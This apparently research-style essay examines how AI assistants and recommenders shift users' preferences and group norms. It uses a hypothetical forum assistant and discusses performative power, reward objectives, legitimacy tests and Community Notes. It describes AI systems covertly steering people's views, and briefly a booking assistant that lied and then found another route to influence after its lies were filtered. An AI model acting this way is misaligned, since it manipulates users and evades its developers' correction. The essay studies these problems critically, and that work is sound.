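Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of a firm's ability to change its users. It is the largest average change that the firm could cause with any action available to it:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of users, and F is the set of actions the firm could take. The data for user u are z(u) now and would be z_f(u) if the firm took action f. The function dist measures the distance between them, and "sup" means the largest value over all actions. Distances are never negative, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel out the way they would in a group average.

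In the forum's first week, the assistant tells members that acceptance of shop links is 0.45, and actual acceptance reaches 0.44. If the assistant could instead convince them that everyone accepts shop links, acceptance would reach 0.88. Its performative power is therefore 0.44, assuming that all members respond alike and that it can report any figure. An experiment that raised the reported figure only to 0.55 would increase acceptance by 0.08. The effect of any single available action is a lower bound on performative power, so this one is too.

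Hardt and colleagues apply this idea to search advertising, using Narayanan and Kalyanam's 2015 estimate from observational data. Moving an advertisement from the second position to the first raised its click rate by 0.48 percentage points. The average click rate in the second position was 2.3%, so this is a relative increase of 21%. Hardt and colleagues conclude that the firm can substantially influence what people click on.

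Extending results from single searches to a whole population relies on the assumption that what one person sees doesn't affect what another clicks on. This is plausible for advertisements but not for norms. If group members influence one another, a trial that changes the advice for a few of them could miss much of the effect of changing it for everyone.

Performative power measures what a firm could change from now on, not what it has already changed. In the forum with a fully moving start, it would leave out the 40 points that the assistant had already added by week ten. It is more useful for judging whether the incentive to influence people is large enough to matter. Hardt and colleagues prove that when performative power is low, a firm can gain little accuracy by steering people instead of learning from current data. In their model of a market, power is greatest when a single firm can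 personalise its decisions, and it can fall to zero when two firms offer interchangeable services.

### What influence costs in knowledge

An agent that changes many people has fewer unaffected people to learn from. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off for a model that repeatedly retrains on a sample of people who respond to it. One question it covers is how well such a model describes the original, unaffected population, which corresponds to the forum's uninfluenced norm.

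Suppose that at most m of the n people in the sample change in response to each round of predictions. Rodemann and colleagues prove an upper limit on the model's extra error compared with the best possible model for the original population. One part of the limit shrinks as the sample grows, but another rises with m/n, so a larger sample doesn't remove it if a fixed share of people respond. If the same proportion of forum members had changed their views after hearing the assistant's advice, its developer could survey ten times as many and still have no guarantee of finding the original norm. Further retraining can also raise the limit, exponentially if the data and the model respond strongly enough to each other.

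One example uses records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Employment offices can use predictions to decide who gets training, which may then help those people find work. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 people, or 3%. If these changes are treated as responses to predictions, the gap between a model's error in the original population and its error in the changed sample is at most about 0.30. The changes account for 0.29 of that limit. For comparison, a forecast of 50% for everyone would have an error of 0.69 on the same scale.

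The limit is loose, and the records don't include any predictions that might have caused the changes. In a second illustration, the researchers simulated training programmes for between 1% and 50% of job seekers and found that the limit rose as more people received training. The guarantee therefore becomes weaker when a model changes more people, but the model's actual error doesn't necessarily rise, because an upper limit can grow while the error stays small.

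In the worst case the theory allows, people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. For instance, regulars who often consult the forum's assistant might adopt its view of shop links, while other members react against it. The assistant would then find good evidence for its estimate among the regulars while the estimate became less accurate for everyone else.

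The altered data are still useful because they show how people respond. Rodemann and colleagues recommend keeping the model fitted before any influence and using the later samples to estimate what share of the population will react. The forum's developer could likewise keep the estimate from before launch as her record of the original norm, and use the weeks after launch to measure b. This works only if the norm doesn't also change for other reasons. When professional joiners sign up, she needs new evidence from people the assistant hasn't reached, and fewer of them remain as the assistant becomes more successful.

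## Which changes in a group's norms are acceptable?

Suppose the developer managed to isolate the assistant's influence and found that it had raised acceptance of shop links from 40% to 60%. She would still have to decide whether that was wrong. Members' views have always come partly from other people, such as moderators, friends and persuasive posters. An assistant that answers questions about the forum adds one more influence. If it refuses to answer, newcomers will ask the regulars, who have leanings of their own.

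Avoiding all influence may not be desirable either. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences and that this influence isn't bad in itself, so the task is to govern it. Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that an AI system can also do wrong by preventing legitimate changes in people's values. An assistant would do this if it held the forum at 40% after members had found good reasons to reconsider.

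### Before, during or after the change

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant has soothed her worries about her health in the meantime, she is content with an outcome that might have horrified her when she made the first request.

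It can also be hard to tell whether someone's view has changed at all. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions changed their answer to the same question 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to have moved to a simpler rule, while others varied without a clear pattern. An AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but it can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

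Much of this noise cancels out in a group. If one answer in ten were the opposite of the member's usual view, measured acceptance in a forum where the true figure is 40% would be about 42%. That much noise can't explain a rise to 60%, though it could explain why any one member's answer changed.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks how to make decisions that may change one's values, such as whether to adopt a child. He proposes treating oneself as a collective of earlier and later selves. A forum's developer would have to weigh members against one another as well as earlier views against later ones. Counting later views is also risky because it gives an agent that can produce supporters a reason to do so.

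### Eight objectives in one forum

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an agent whose actions can change the standard by which people score it. A made-up version of the forum shows how the objectives differ. Each week for ten weeks, the assistant either encourages shop links or stays neutral. A week of encouragement scores −1 by the forum's old standard and +1 by a new one, and a neutral week scores 0 by both. Professionals joining the forum will bring in the new standard by week 6, but if the assistant encourages links earlier, the new standard takes effect the week after and remains in place for the rest of the ten weeks.

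| Objective | Standard that scores each week | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one members hold that week | Encourages links from week 1 |
| Final reward | The one they hold at the end | Encourages links from week 1 |
| Initial reward | The one they held at the start | Stays neutral throughout |
| Natural shifts reward | The one they would have held that week without the assistant | Encourages links from week 6 |
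| Constrained real-time reward | The one they hold that week, but the assistant may not alter how it develops | Encourages links from week 6 |
| Myopic reward | The one they hold now, counting only the coming week | Encourages links from week 6 |
| Privileged reward | One that the developer considers correct | Depends on her choice |
| ParetoUD | Every standard the forum could come to hold, each with a veto | Stays neutral throughout |

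Under real-time reward, early encouragement loses 1 point in the first week and gains 9 afterwards, for a total of 8, while waiting for the joiners gains only 5. This calculation assumes that the old members' dislike and the new members' enjoyment are on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues point out that if an earlier self could exaggerate its scores to block a change, the later self could exaggerate in reply, and so on without end. Forum members could exaggerate in this way when answering a survey.

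Under final reward, early encouragement scores a full 10 points, because the objections members had before they changed their minds don't count. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training language models on human ratings, since raters judge an answer after it may already have persuaded them. Initial reward has the opposite fault, reward lock-in. The assistant stays neutral even after the joiners arrive, because only the original preferences count.

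The next three objectives seem sensible in this example, but each can lead to bad behavior. Suppose members want a bigger forum but would hate it once it was crowded. Without the assistant, the forum would stay small and members would still want it to grow. Under natural shifts reward, the assistant therefore promotes growth and makes them miserable, like the agent that turned a man into a poet against his later wishes. The constrained version forbids this because growth would change members' views, but it also forbids beneficial changes for the same reason. In all five examples for which Carroll and colleagues list the best policies, the constrained version has the agent do nothing or keep to its default. A myopic assistant might use clickbait titles.

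Privileged reward works only if the developer already knows which standard is right. Even then, an agent that pursues what people want under that standard can lead them away from it, as the poet's case shows.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, tries to avoid that choice. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

where θ is any standard that people could come to hold and EU_θ is the expected total score under it. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that no other passing policy could improve on for one standard without doing worse by another. In the forum, this would allow the assistant to remove scams if both standards favoured doing so. It could never encourage shop links, however, because the old standard keeps its veto even after everyone has abandoned it.

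Kanwal and Tran object that this criterion would often recommend inaction, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In four of their five examples, the agent does nothing or keeps to its default. In the fifth, a man drinks too little water, and the agent makes him anxious about dehydration so that he will drink more. Carroll and colleagues mark that outcome as hard to judge. They also suggest that if no action meets the criterion, developers should reconsider whether to build the system.

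A more sophisticated formula may not solve the problem, because the numbers that describe Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories would fit a welcome change equally well. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a welcome change in Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but is glad of the nudges once she has more energy. Someone who approves of nudging Diana but disapproves of converting Bob must be relying on information that the formula leaves out.

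### Three tests of legitimacy

Several proposed tests use such information. Each can be applied to the original case, in which the assistant's encouraging tone raised acceptance from 40% to 60% without anyone noticing the tone.

One test is whether the change would have happened without the assistant, so ordinary drift is acceptable. The forum would have stayed at 40% without the assistant, so all 20 points of the rise are unacceptable by this test. If new members would have raised the norm to 50% anyway, the developer would have no objection to those 10 points.

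The test depends on what "without the assistant" means. Carroll and others earlier proposed using how users would change if a recommender showed them random items. That baseline is easy to calculate but hardly natural. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor. For the forum, it might be a volunteer moderator, who would also influence the people she advised.

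The test also treats all departures from the baseline alike. Suppose members believed that only 10% of the others accepted shop links, and the assistant truthfully told them it was 40%. Some would start posting links, and the test would count this as undue influence even though the assistant had only corrected a mistake.

**Did people want to change in this way?** *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that causal analysis can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. It proposes learning people's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. People also have preferences about what they will like in future, and one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them.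 People care about how a change comes about too, so someone who welcomes learning from experience may still object to manipulation.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should ask users before showing them something likely to change their preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. Before launch, the forum's developer could ask members whether they would mind becoming more relaxed about shop links, and which means of influencing them they would accept. A member might agree to hear the sellers' arguments but not to a slanted tone. The assistant fails this test because nobody agreed to its tone.

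Some people would probably refuse any such request. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. They wanted to make their own decisions or worried about bias, which some expected from the left and others from the right. The other 82% would not necessarily welcome such influence.

To get consent, the developer would have to know the effect in advance, but she discovered the assistant's lean only afterwards. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a system could first change people's meta-preferences and then get their consent. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a recommender could change them.

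**Could people notice, question and reverse the change?** Ammann judges a change in values by how it happened, not by whether the resulting values are good. In her example, three people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love the music. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate because he directed it himself and could have stopped at any time, whereas Elsa largely couldn't do either. Finley's interest comes from videos suggested by a recommender system. Ammann considers this case ambiguous because Finley was free to stop watching, but didn't set out to like jazz and may have found the videos hard to resist.

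The forum's assistant fails this test too, because members couldn't question a tone they hadn't noticed. The same rise to 60% would pass if the assistant had openly made the case for shop links, members had argued about it, and some had changed their minds. Both changes would fail the drift test.

A change in a norm is harder to reverse than a change in a taste. Finley can stop watching jazz videos, but a forum member who notices the slant and corrects her own opinion still has to deal with what everyone else now expects. If the group's starting point has itself moved, withdrawing the assistant won't undo the change either. Members would need some way to reopen the question together.

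Ammann acknowledges that her account is incomplete. It would also rule out some changes that many people would welcome, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful without giving them a way to back out. She accepts this because she thinks dropping the requirement that people can back out risks much worse outcomes.

### Is performative prediction the right frame?

Ammann uses performative power, a measure of how much a firm could change its users, to explain how AI might cause illegitimate change. A firm that profits from accurate predictions has a reason to make people more predictable, which may simplify or homogenise what they value. For example, an AI assistant could make its predictions more accurate by narrowing someone's tastes until she always wanted a burger and fries.

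Micah Carroll, who led the comparison of the eight objectives, has disputed this explanation. He argues that an agent might gain by making people less predictable if their new values were easier to satisfy. Most recommenders also don't plan far enough ahead to consider how predictable a user will be next month. Carroll therefore regards most observed homogenisation as an accidental side effect, and worries more about agents that learn to influence people because doing so increases their reward. For that problem, he prefers the reinforcement learning framework, which makes fewer assumptions about how the agent and the person interact.

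Ammann largely agreed, and clarified that the pressure towards predictability comes from prediction combined with a firm's commercial aims. She added that whether an effect is accidental depends on where one draws the boundary, since a company that keeps adjusting its recommender may in effect be selecting for influence. Carroll and colleagues formally define an influence incentive broadly enough to include accidental side effects.

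The forum assistant gained nothing from its encouraging tone, so performative prediction describes its effect well, and we don't need reinforcement learning to explain its incentives. The change in the forum's norms was still illegitimate by Ammann's test, which doesn't require a motive. Motive matters more for whether the developer's correction lasts. An assistant whose bias is accidental stays corrected, but one that gains from influencing members may find another way to do it, as the booking assistant did when researchers filtered out its lies.

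### When members disagree about the change

All three tests are easier to apply to one person than to a group. Suppose the forum has 100 members. Before the assistant arrived, 40 accepted shop links and 60 objected. The assistant then persuaded 20 of the objectors to accept them. If members vote according to their current views, a proposal to welcome shop links would have failed before launch but would pass by 60 to 40 afterwards, so the result depends on when the developer asks.

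She might try to solve this by excluding the votes of the 20 converts, whose views the assistant changed. That would leave a tie at 40 each, but it would also disregard people who may have changed their minds for good reasons. The process test could help her decide whether to count them, but not what the 40 remaining objectors are owed. Some of those objectors may have joined because the forum was free of advertising, and they have lost that whether or not the majority changed its mind legitimately.

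Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could treat a group's combined preferences as a single changing standard. This would make the mathematics manageable, but a rise in the combined standard from 40% to 60% would look the same whether the remaining objectors were mildly annoyed or about to leave.

### Contentment that the agent has produced

An agent that changes a group's norms may also make members satisfied with the change. A developer therefore can't be sure that a change is acceptable just because members are still happy with it a year later.

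Some evidence suggests that users' approval is a poor guide to which changes are acceptable. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace her moral judgements or lead her to act against her values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up than average. Some users later regretted sending messages the AI had written for them, and "it wasn't me" was a recurring phrase.

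The ratings show users' approval at the time, which may not be their settled judgement, and the study can't show that the harmful features caused that approval. Sharma and colleagues also note that people may simply want to defer to someone else, which isn't always harmful. Still, an agent that treated approval as proof of legitimacy would be most confident in some of the cases that most needed checking.

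Philosophers discussed a similar problem, *adaptive preferences*, long before chatbots. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox prefers to go without the grapes only because he can't have them, so his preference gives no reason to think he is better off without them. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what is possible. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, so the change would also fail Ammann's test.

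Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to social inequality in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One of the women she describes, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln in India for less pay than the men, with no prospect of promotion, and didn't protest. Nussbaum argues that such acceptance can't show that the arrangement is just. She proposes judging a society by what people are able to do and be, such as living in good health and taking part in politics.

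On the forum, some of the remaining 40 objectors may stop complaining because complaining has achieved nothing. A few may eventually say they never really minded. An assistant that treats complaints as evidence of the group's norms would conclude that more members accept shop links, and would encourage the links more confidently. The developer could check this conclusion by opening a section without shop links. If many of the members who had seemed content moved there, they had seemed content because they had no alternative.

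This check would miss people whose wishes had changed more deeply. Adapting to circumstances isn't always a mistake either, since someone who can no longer run may come to love swimming. Nussbaum's approach avoids relying on what people say they want, but it requires someone to decide what every person ought to be able to do, and a developer who applied it would be making that decision for her users.

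### Changing a norm on purpose

Sometimes the existing norm is the problem. Suppose regulars on another forum mock women who ask beginners' questions, and most members call it harmless. An agent that aimed to preserve the uninfluenced norm would keep the mockery going. ParetoUD would rule out any attempt to change the norm, because the change would be worse by the mockers' standard. Ratings wouldn't help much, because many of the women who minded would already have left.

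Kanwal and Tran concede that comparison with no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences are discriminatory or violent, and that protecting people's agency may then require intervention. They point out that societies already shape preferences deliberately, for example by teaching tolerance and fairness in schools and discouraging smoking through public health campaigns.

They propose five constraints on an AI system's influence. It should avoid setting people's immediate wants against their deeper values, and people should endorse the outcome when they look back on it. Changes in people's preferences should be limited in size and speed. The system shouldn't increase people's factual errors, and when it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

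Under the constraint on factual errors, how the assistant may reduce the mockery depends on what most members think of it. If most privately disliked it but thought the others approved, like the landlords who misjudged their colleagues, the assistant could tell the group that most members disliked it. If most really did approve, saying this would be a lie, so the assistant would have to argue openly against the majority, or a moderator would have to impose a rule.

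The constraint requiring later endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because the agent can help produce the endorsement. Limits on the size and speed of change reduce this risk, but someone has to set them. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the limits or the baseline, and say that such choices involve value judgements as well as facts.

The main objection to deliberate change is therefore about who has the authority to make it. A company that runs assistants in thousands of forums could spread its own view of good conduct through all of them. Respondents in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* named designers, commercial companies, governments and religious bodies as possible sources of bias, and any of these might claim to be improving a norm. A vote of current members would avoid outside control, but on this forum it would probably protect the mockery. The women who face it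 have the strongest claim to be heard, though members may reasonably disagree about whether a comment is harassment or blunt criticism of someone's joinery.

Human moderators face the same disagreements, but a moderator usually announces a rule under her own name, and members can argue with her or ask the owner to replace her. An assistant that gradually changes opinions in thousands of private conversations gives members no specific decision to challenge. The forum could reduce this difference by adopting the rule in public and limiting the assistant to explaining and applying it, so that members know who made the decision and how to contest it. The owner would still have to find and consult the women who had left, because consulting only current members would leave out the people the old norm had harmed most.

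## What can weaken the loop, and at what cost?

When a forum's owner publicly announces a rule, the assistant has one less decision to make. But most norms never become rules, and the assistant will keep estimating those from what members do. The assistant's developer can weaken the loop at any of four links: output, members' uptake, observation or updating.

Some loops are worth keeping. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. A high-risk prediction prompts extra care, which may prevent the readmission. The prediction would then be wrong, but its purpose is to help the patient. A developer who cancelled every effect of her model would also lose useful ones like this.

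### Penalising changes in users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting before deployment how a recommender would change its users' preferences, and then training it to change them less.

The researchers base the prediction on records of the lists that earlier recommenders showed and the items users picked. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates what she will prefer next. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so they assume a formula that turns preferences into choices, and adjust the network until the choices it implies match the users' real ones. To test a new recommender, they let it pick a list for a simulated user, draw her choice from the model, add both to her history and repeat.

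They then have to decide which changes to allow. They define *safe shifts* as changes they trust not to be especially harmful, and use two versions. In one, the user keeps her initial preferences. In the other, her preferences develop as they would if she saw random items. The penalty measures how much less she would have valued the chosen items on the safe path:

penalty = sum over all steps of E[x·u − x·u_safe]

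Here x describes the item she chose, u is her preferences at that step, and u_safe is her preferences on the safe path. The product x·u is how much she values the item. A recommender that gets her to like something she used to dislike gets a high x·u but also a large penalty.

In simulations, the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The recommendations' score rose from −0.08 to 6.21 when judged by users' initial preferences, and from −1.09 to 4.57 when judged by the preferences users would have had if shown random items. The sum of these three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05, which is unsurprising because training maximised that sum.

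The researchers also trained recommenders on the learned user model, without access to the rules that governed the simulated users. The penalised recommender still scored 15.52 on users' true preferences, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model ranked the two correctly but predicted 7.17 for the unpenalised one, so a developer who relied on it would have underestimated the harm.

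The method depends on predicting people's reactions, including reactions to recommendations unlike any in the records. Carroll and colleagues tested it only on simulated users who did not influence one another, in a setting designed to reward manipulation. They also warn that penalising every departure from initial preferences would encourage a system to keep users from changing. The random baseline is hard to apply to the forum because random advice about shop links would change what members expect of one another.

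Regularisation and shorter horizons don't require a model of the user. However, regularisation can bias the assistant's estimate, and a shorter horizon makes the assistant ignore delayed harm.

### Changing how people respond

Users can also protect themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model a *reactive* user who becomes less likely to click each time she finds that her opinion has moved too far from where it began. When she clicks, her next opinion is a weighted average of her innate opinion, her neighbours' opinions and the recommendation. When she doesn't, the average leaves out the recommendation. They prove that if clicking every time would move her opinion too far, her chance of clicking eventually falls to zero.

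Suppose everyone's innate opinion is 0, the platform always recommends 1, and the three weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If everyone keeps clicking, opinions settle at 0.43. If one user who has no influence on the others stops clicking, her opinion settles at 0.18. It stays above 0 because her neighbours still pass on what they have absorbed from the recommendations.

A user who follows the policy also gives up the content permanently, because the policy never lets her clicking recover. This is worthwhile only if she cares enough about keeping her opinion. To follow the policy, she has to remember what she used to think, which people in the co-writing experiment apparently did badly. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh support their proofs with numerical simulations, not experiments on people.

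Labelling AI contributions demands less of users, but its effect varies. People who thought their partner was an AI were less willing to adopt its description of a tangram, but more willing to follow its judgement of faces. Community Notes, a system on X, provides a field test. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

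In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI writer there for three months and compared its 1,614 notes, all labelled as AI-written, with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and the advantage was smaller among raters closer to either extreme. People can therefore prefer an AI's work even when it is labelled. The test had no unlabelled AI notes, so it can't show whether the label changed the ratings.

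Limiting the number of agents might do more, though the evidence from the tangram game comes from one group per condition. Community Notes limits each AI writer's output according to its past success. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that a writer may submit 50 notes a day if its net success rate is 10%, and 500 if it is 20%. This limits poor notes but not AI influence. In June 2026, one AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed to everyone. A forum that wanted to limit influence would have to cap the agents' combined share, and would lose some useful answers.

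The assistant could also present several views instead of one summary of what the group thinks. It might tell a newcomer that two in five members accept shop links, and then give each side's reasons. This would keep the minority visible, but the reported proportions could still be wrong or slanted. Newcomers would also have to decide for themselves whether to post a link, when many only wanted to know if they could.

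### Choosing cleaner evidence

If members state their opinions in public, some will say what they think the others want to hear. The developer can reduce this by asking privately. People in the face-judging experiment carried over the network's bias even when they answered before seeing its answer, so the developer also has to ask members before they have used the assistant. A private answer can still reflect what a member has picked up from others.

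Ratings can have the same problem, because a rater may judge one note after learning something from another. Li and Bakker did not know the order in which raters saw the notes on a post, so they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on it. The AI notes still scored higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18, but only 13,721 of the 108,169 ratings were left. Although this check made the comparison fairer, it did not show what raters would have thought of each note alone.

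The agent can also give less weight to evidence it has influenced. Suppose nine in ten forum members consult the assistant and the rest stay at 0.40. With the original feedback strength of 0.8 and lean of 0.05, those who consult it settle at 0.54 if it learns from everyone. If it learns only from members who don't consult it, those who do settle at 0.44, because the lean no longer feeds back into the estimate. However, the sample is then a tenth the size, which roughly triples the typical sampling error. Members who avoid the assistant may also have unusual views, or hear its advice second-hand.

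Miller and colleagues used a version of this idea to test the Community Writer component that predicts which posts will receive a note that raters find helpful. They tested it only against notes by other writers, because the Community Writer's own notes depended on the component's predictions. In training, however, a post counted as a success if it received a helpful note from any writer, including the Community Writer, so the component still learned partly from results it had influenced.

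A record of the norm from before launch is free of the assistant's influence, but it becomes less accurate as new members join and old ones change their minds. Suppose the forum's assistant bases its estimate on a weighted average of the current share and the original 0.40. The table shows where acceptance settles, with the usual lean and feedback strength, if the norm would have stayed at 0.40 or risen to 0.70 without the assistant's influence.

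| Weight on the old record | Uninfluenced norm still 0.40 | Uninfluenced norm now 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Half | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| All | 0.44 | 0.50 |

If nothing else has changed, relying on the record alone reduces the assistant's effect from 20 points to 4. But if the group has changed, the assistant keeps acceptance 20 points lower than it would otherwise be. New surveys of people the assistant hasn't reached would reduce this error.

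The record helps most when members take the current norm as their starting point. With half the weight on the record, acceptance in that forum settles at 50% instead of rising to 100%. But acceptance would also return to 50% after any change members made for their own reasons.

### Learning more slowly

The developer could have the assistant move its estimate only a tenth of the way toward each week's observation. In the original forum, the estimate would still end up at 0.60, but it would take about 34 weeks instead of about three to cover half the distance from 0.40.

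The assistant would be equally slow to follow real change. If the joiners raised the uninfluenced norm by ten points, the assistant's estimate would again need about 34 weeks to cover half of the resulting rise. Slower learning doesn't separate the group's own change from the assistant's effect. It mainly gives the developer more time to find the lean, so it achieves little unless someone is looking for it.

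### Asking members to approve a change

The assistant could propose a changed norm and wait for members to ratify it, instead of updating automatically. Community Notes works somewhat like this, because AI systems may write notes but only people rate them. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argued for this division of labour and for training the AI writers on the ratings. They also warned that notes might become uniformly bland, that AI writers might learn to sound helpful without being accurate, and that raters might have more notes than they could handle.

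By September 2026, a year after AI writers joined Community Notes, the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86%. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that the Community Writer produced 52% of shown notes using only 22% of all ratings. It filters its drafts with models trained on earlier ratings and deletes notes that are doing badly. On 42% of posts with a helpful note, no human had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that human writers saw the AI note and were satisfied, but some may not have looked.

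Human approval therefore doesn't break the loop, because ratings train the writer, and the writer supplies about half of the notes from which raters might learn what a good note looks like. The reported results measure volume, speed and approval, so they can't show whether raters' standards have changed. To find out, X could have new and long-standing raters judge a fixed set of old notes every few months, though the two groups might differ for other reasons.

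X has also tried giving people a larger part in writing notes. In Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, an AI drafts a note and revises it in response to ratings and written suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. The revisions generally improved the notes, but only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The posts may have been harder to write notes for, since about three quarters had attracted no other kind of note.

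Participation was a large part of the problem. The median collaborative note had five raters, compared with 23 for the median human note. Only 40.9% of those who rated the first version of a revised note returned to rate the second. Participants were also more experienced and more politically polarised than other raters. If the forum put every small change in its norms to a vote, a few committed regulars might decide most of them.

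The AI also used suggestions selectively, adopting 37.7% of those that criticised sources but only 1.2% of those that expressed value judgements. That may be sensible in a factual note, but a norm consists largely of value judgements. If the assistant decides which objections count, members have only an advisory role.

A vote also can't undo influence that has already reached the voters, such as the 20 objectors whom the assistant persuaded. The forum could require support from both sellers and hobbyists, as Community Notes requires agreement between people who usually disagree. This would make it harder for the assistant to change a norm by persuading only one side, but it would also let either side block welcome changes.

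### Keeping the written norm open

If the assistant's understanding of a norm is written down, members can challenge it more easily. Some developers already train language models on a *constitution*, a written set of principles for the model's behaviour. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about a thousand Americans to help write one in 2023. Participants proposed principles and voted on them, and researchers grouped and rewrote the results. The public version emphasised objectivity and accessibility more than Anthropic's own did.

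*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that a model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on the standard constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that principles chosen by most participants also govern the model for people who disagreed with them. *C3AI* (2025) points out that researchers had not examined how closely such a model follows each principle. The public constitution was written once, so it can become outdated.

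In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a document that people keep revising and that marks each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves the matter open until someone has to apply it. A contested provision has a main text and a minority text, and the same body drafts both so that the minority's version isn't worse written. A disagreement counts as contested only if it survives informed discussion, comes from a recognisable group and concerns values rather than facts. On the forum, the written norm could record that many hobbyists object to shop links, even after a majority had accepted them. The record would also show whether the same people lost every revision.

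Beltoft and colleagues simulated the process with 1,000 citizens and a 50-member committee. Half the committee members were developers, whom the researchers assumed to be honest. The process withstood attempts to insert harmful provisions until more than 55% of citizens acted in bad faith. But even with no bad actors, an average of 465 items were still waiting for review after 100 rounds. Reserving three quarters of the seats for developers made the process much more robust but gave citizens less power.

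In the simulation, each honest committee member has a fixed 85% chance of judging a proposal correctly, so the majority corrects individual mistakes. This leaves out the most important danger here, which is that members who learned their standards from the same assistant would tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more voters would not help.

### Measures that work against each other

| Measure | Link | What it needs to know | What it gives up | Evidence, and whether from people |
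|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise changes in users | Output | How people will react, and which changes are safe | Engagement and some harmless change | Simulated users |
| Users cut back | Uptake | What they used to think | Useful content | Mathematical model |
| Label AI contributions | Uptake | Which contributions are AI-written | Little, but may increase trust | People, with mixed results |
| Limit the share of agents | Uptake | Which members are agents | Speed and coverage | People, one group per condition |
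| Present several views | Uptake | The real range of views | A simple answer | Proposal |
| Ask privately, before exposure | Observation | Who has not yet used the agent | Members' time | People, but only on the timing |
| Discount exposed evidence | Observation | Who heard what, even second-hand | Much of the data | Forum calculation |
| Keep a dated record | Observation | The norm before launch | Some real change | Forum calculation |
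| Learn more slowly | Updating | How fast the group really changes | Speed in following real change | Forum calculation |
| Require ratification | Updating | Who should have a vote | Speed and members' time | People, but for notes on posts |
| Keep a written norm open | Updating | Which disagreements will last | A single clear rule | Simulated citizens |

Some of these measures conflict. Members are more likely to answer a poll honestly if it is anonymous, but the developer has to know what each member has read in order to give less weight to answers the assistant may have influenced. She could ask respondents how often they use the assistant, which protects their privacy but misses advice that reached them through other people.

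A member's answer is least influenced by others before a public debate, but the debate may give her good reasons to change it. The forum could poll members privately, publish the result, debate it and then vote. The poll would record what members thought before the debate, and they could still change their minds when they vote. Even an accurate poll, once published, would change what members expect of one another.
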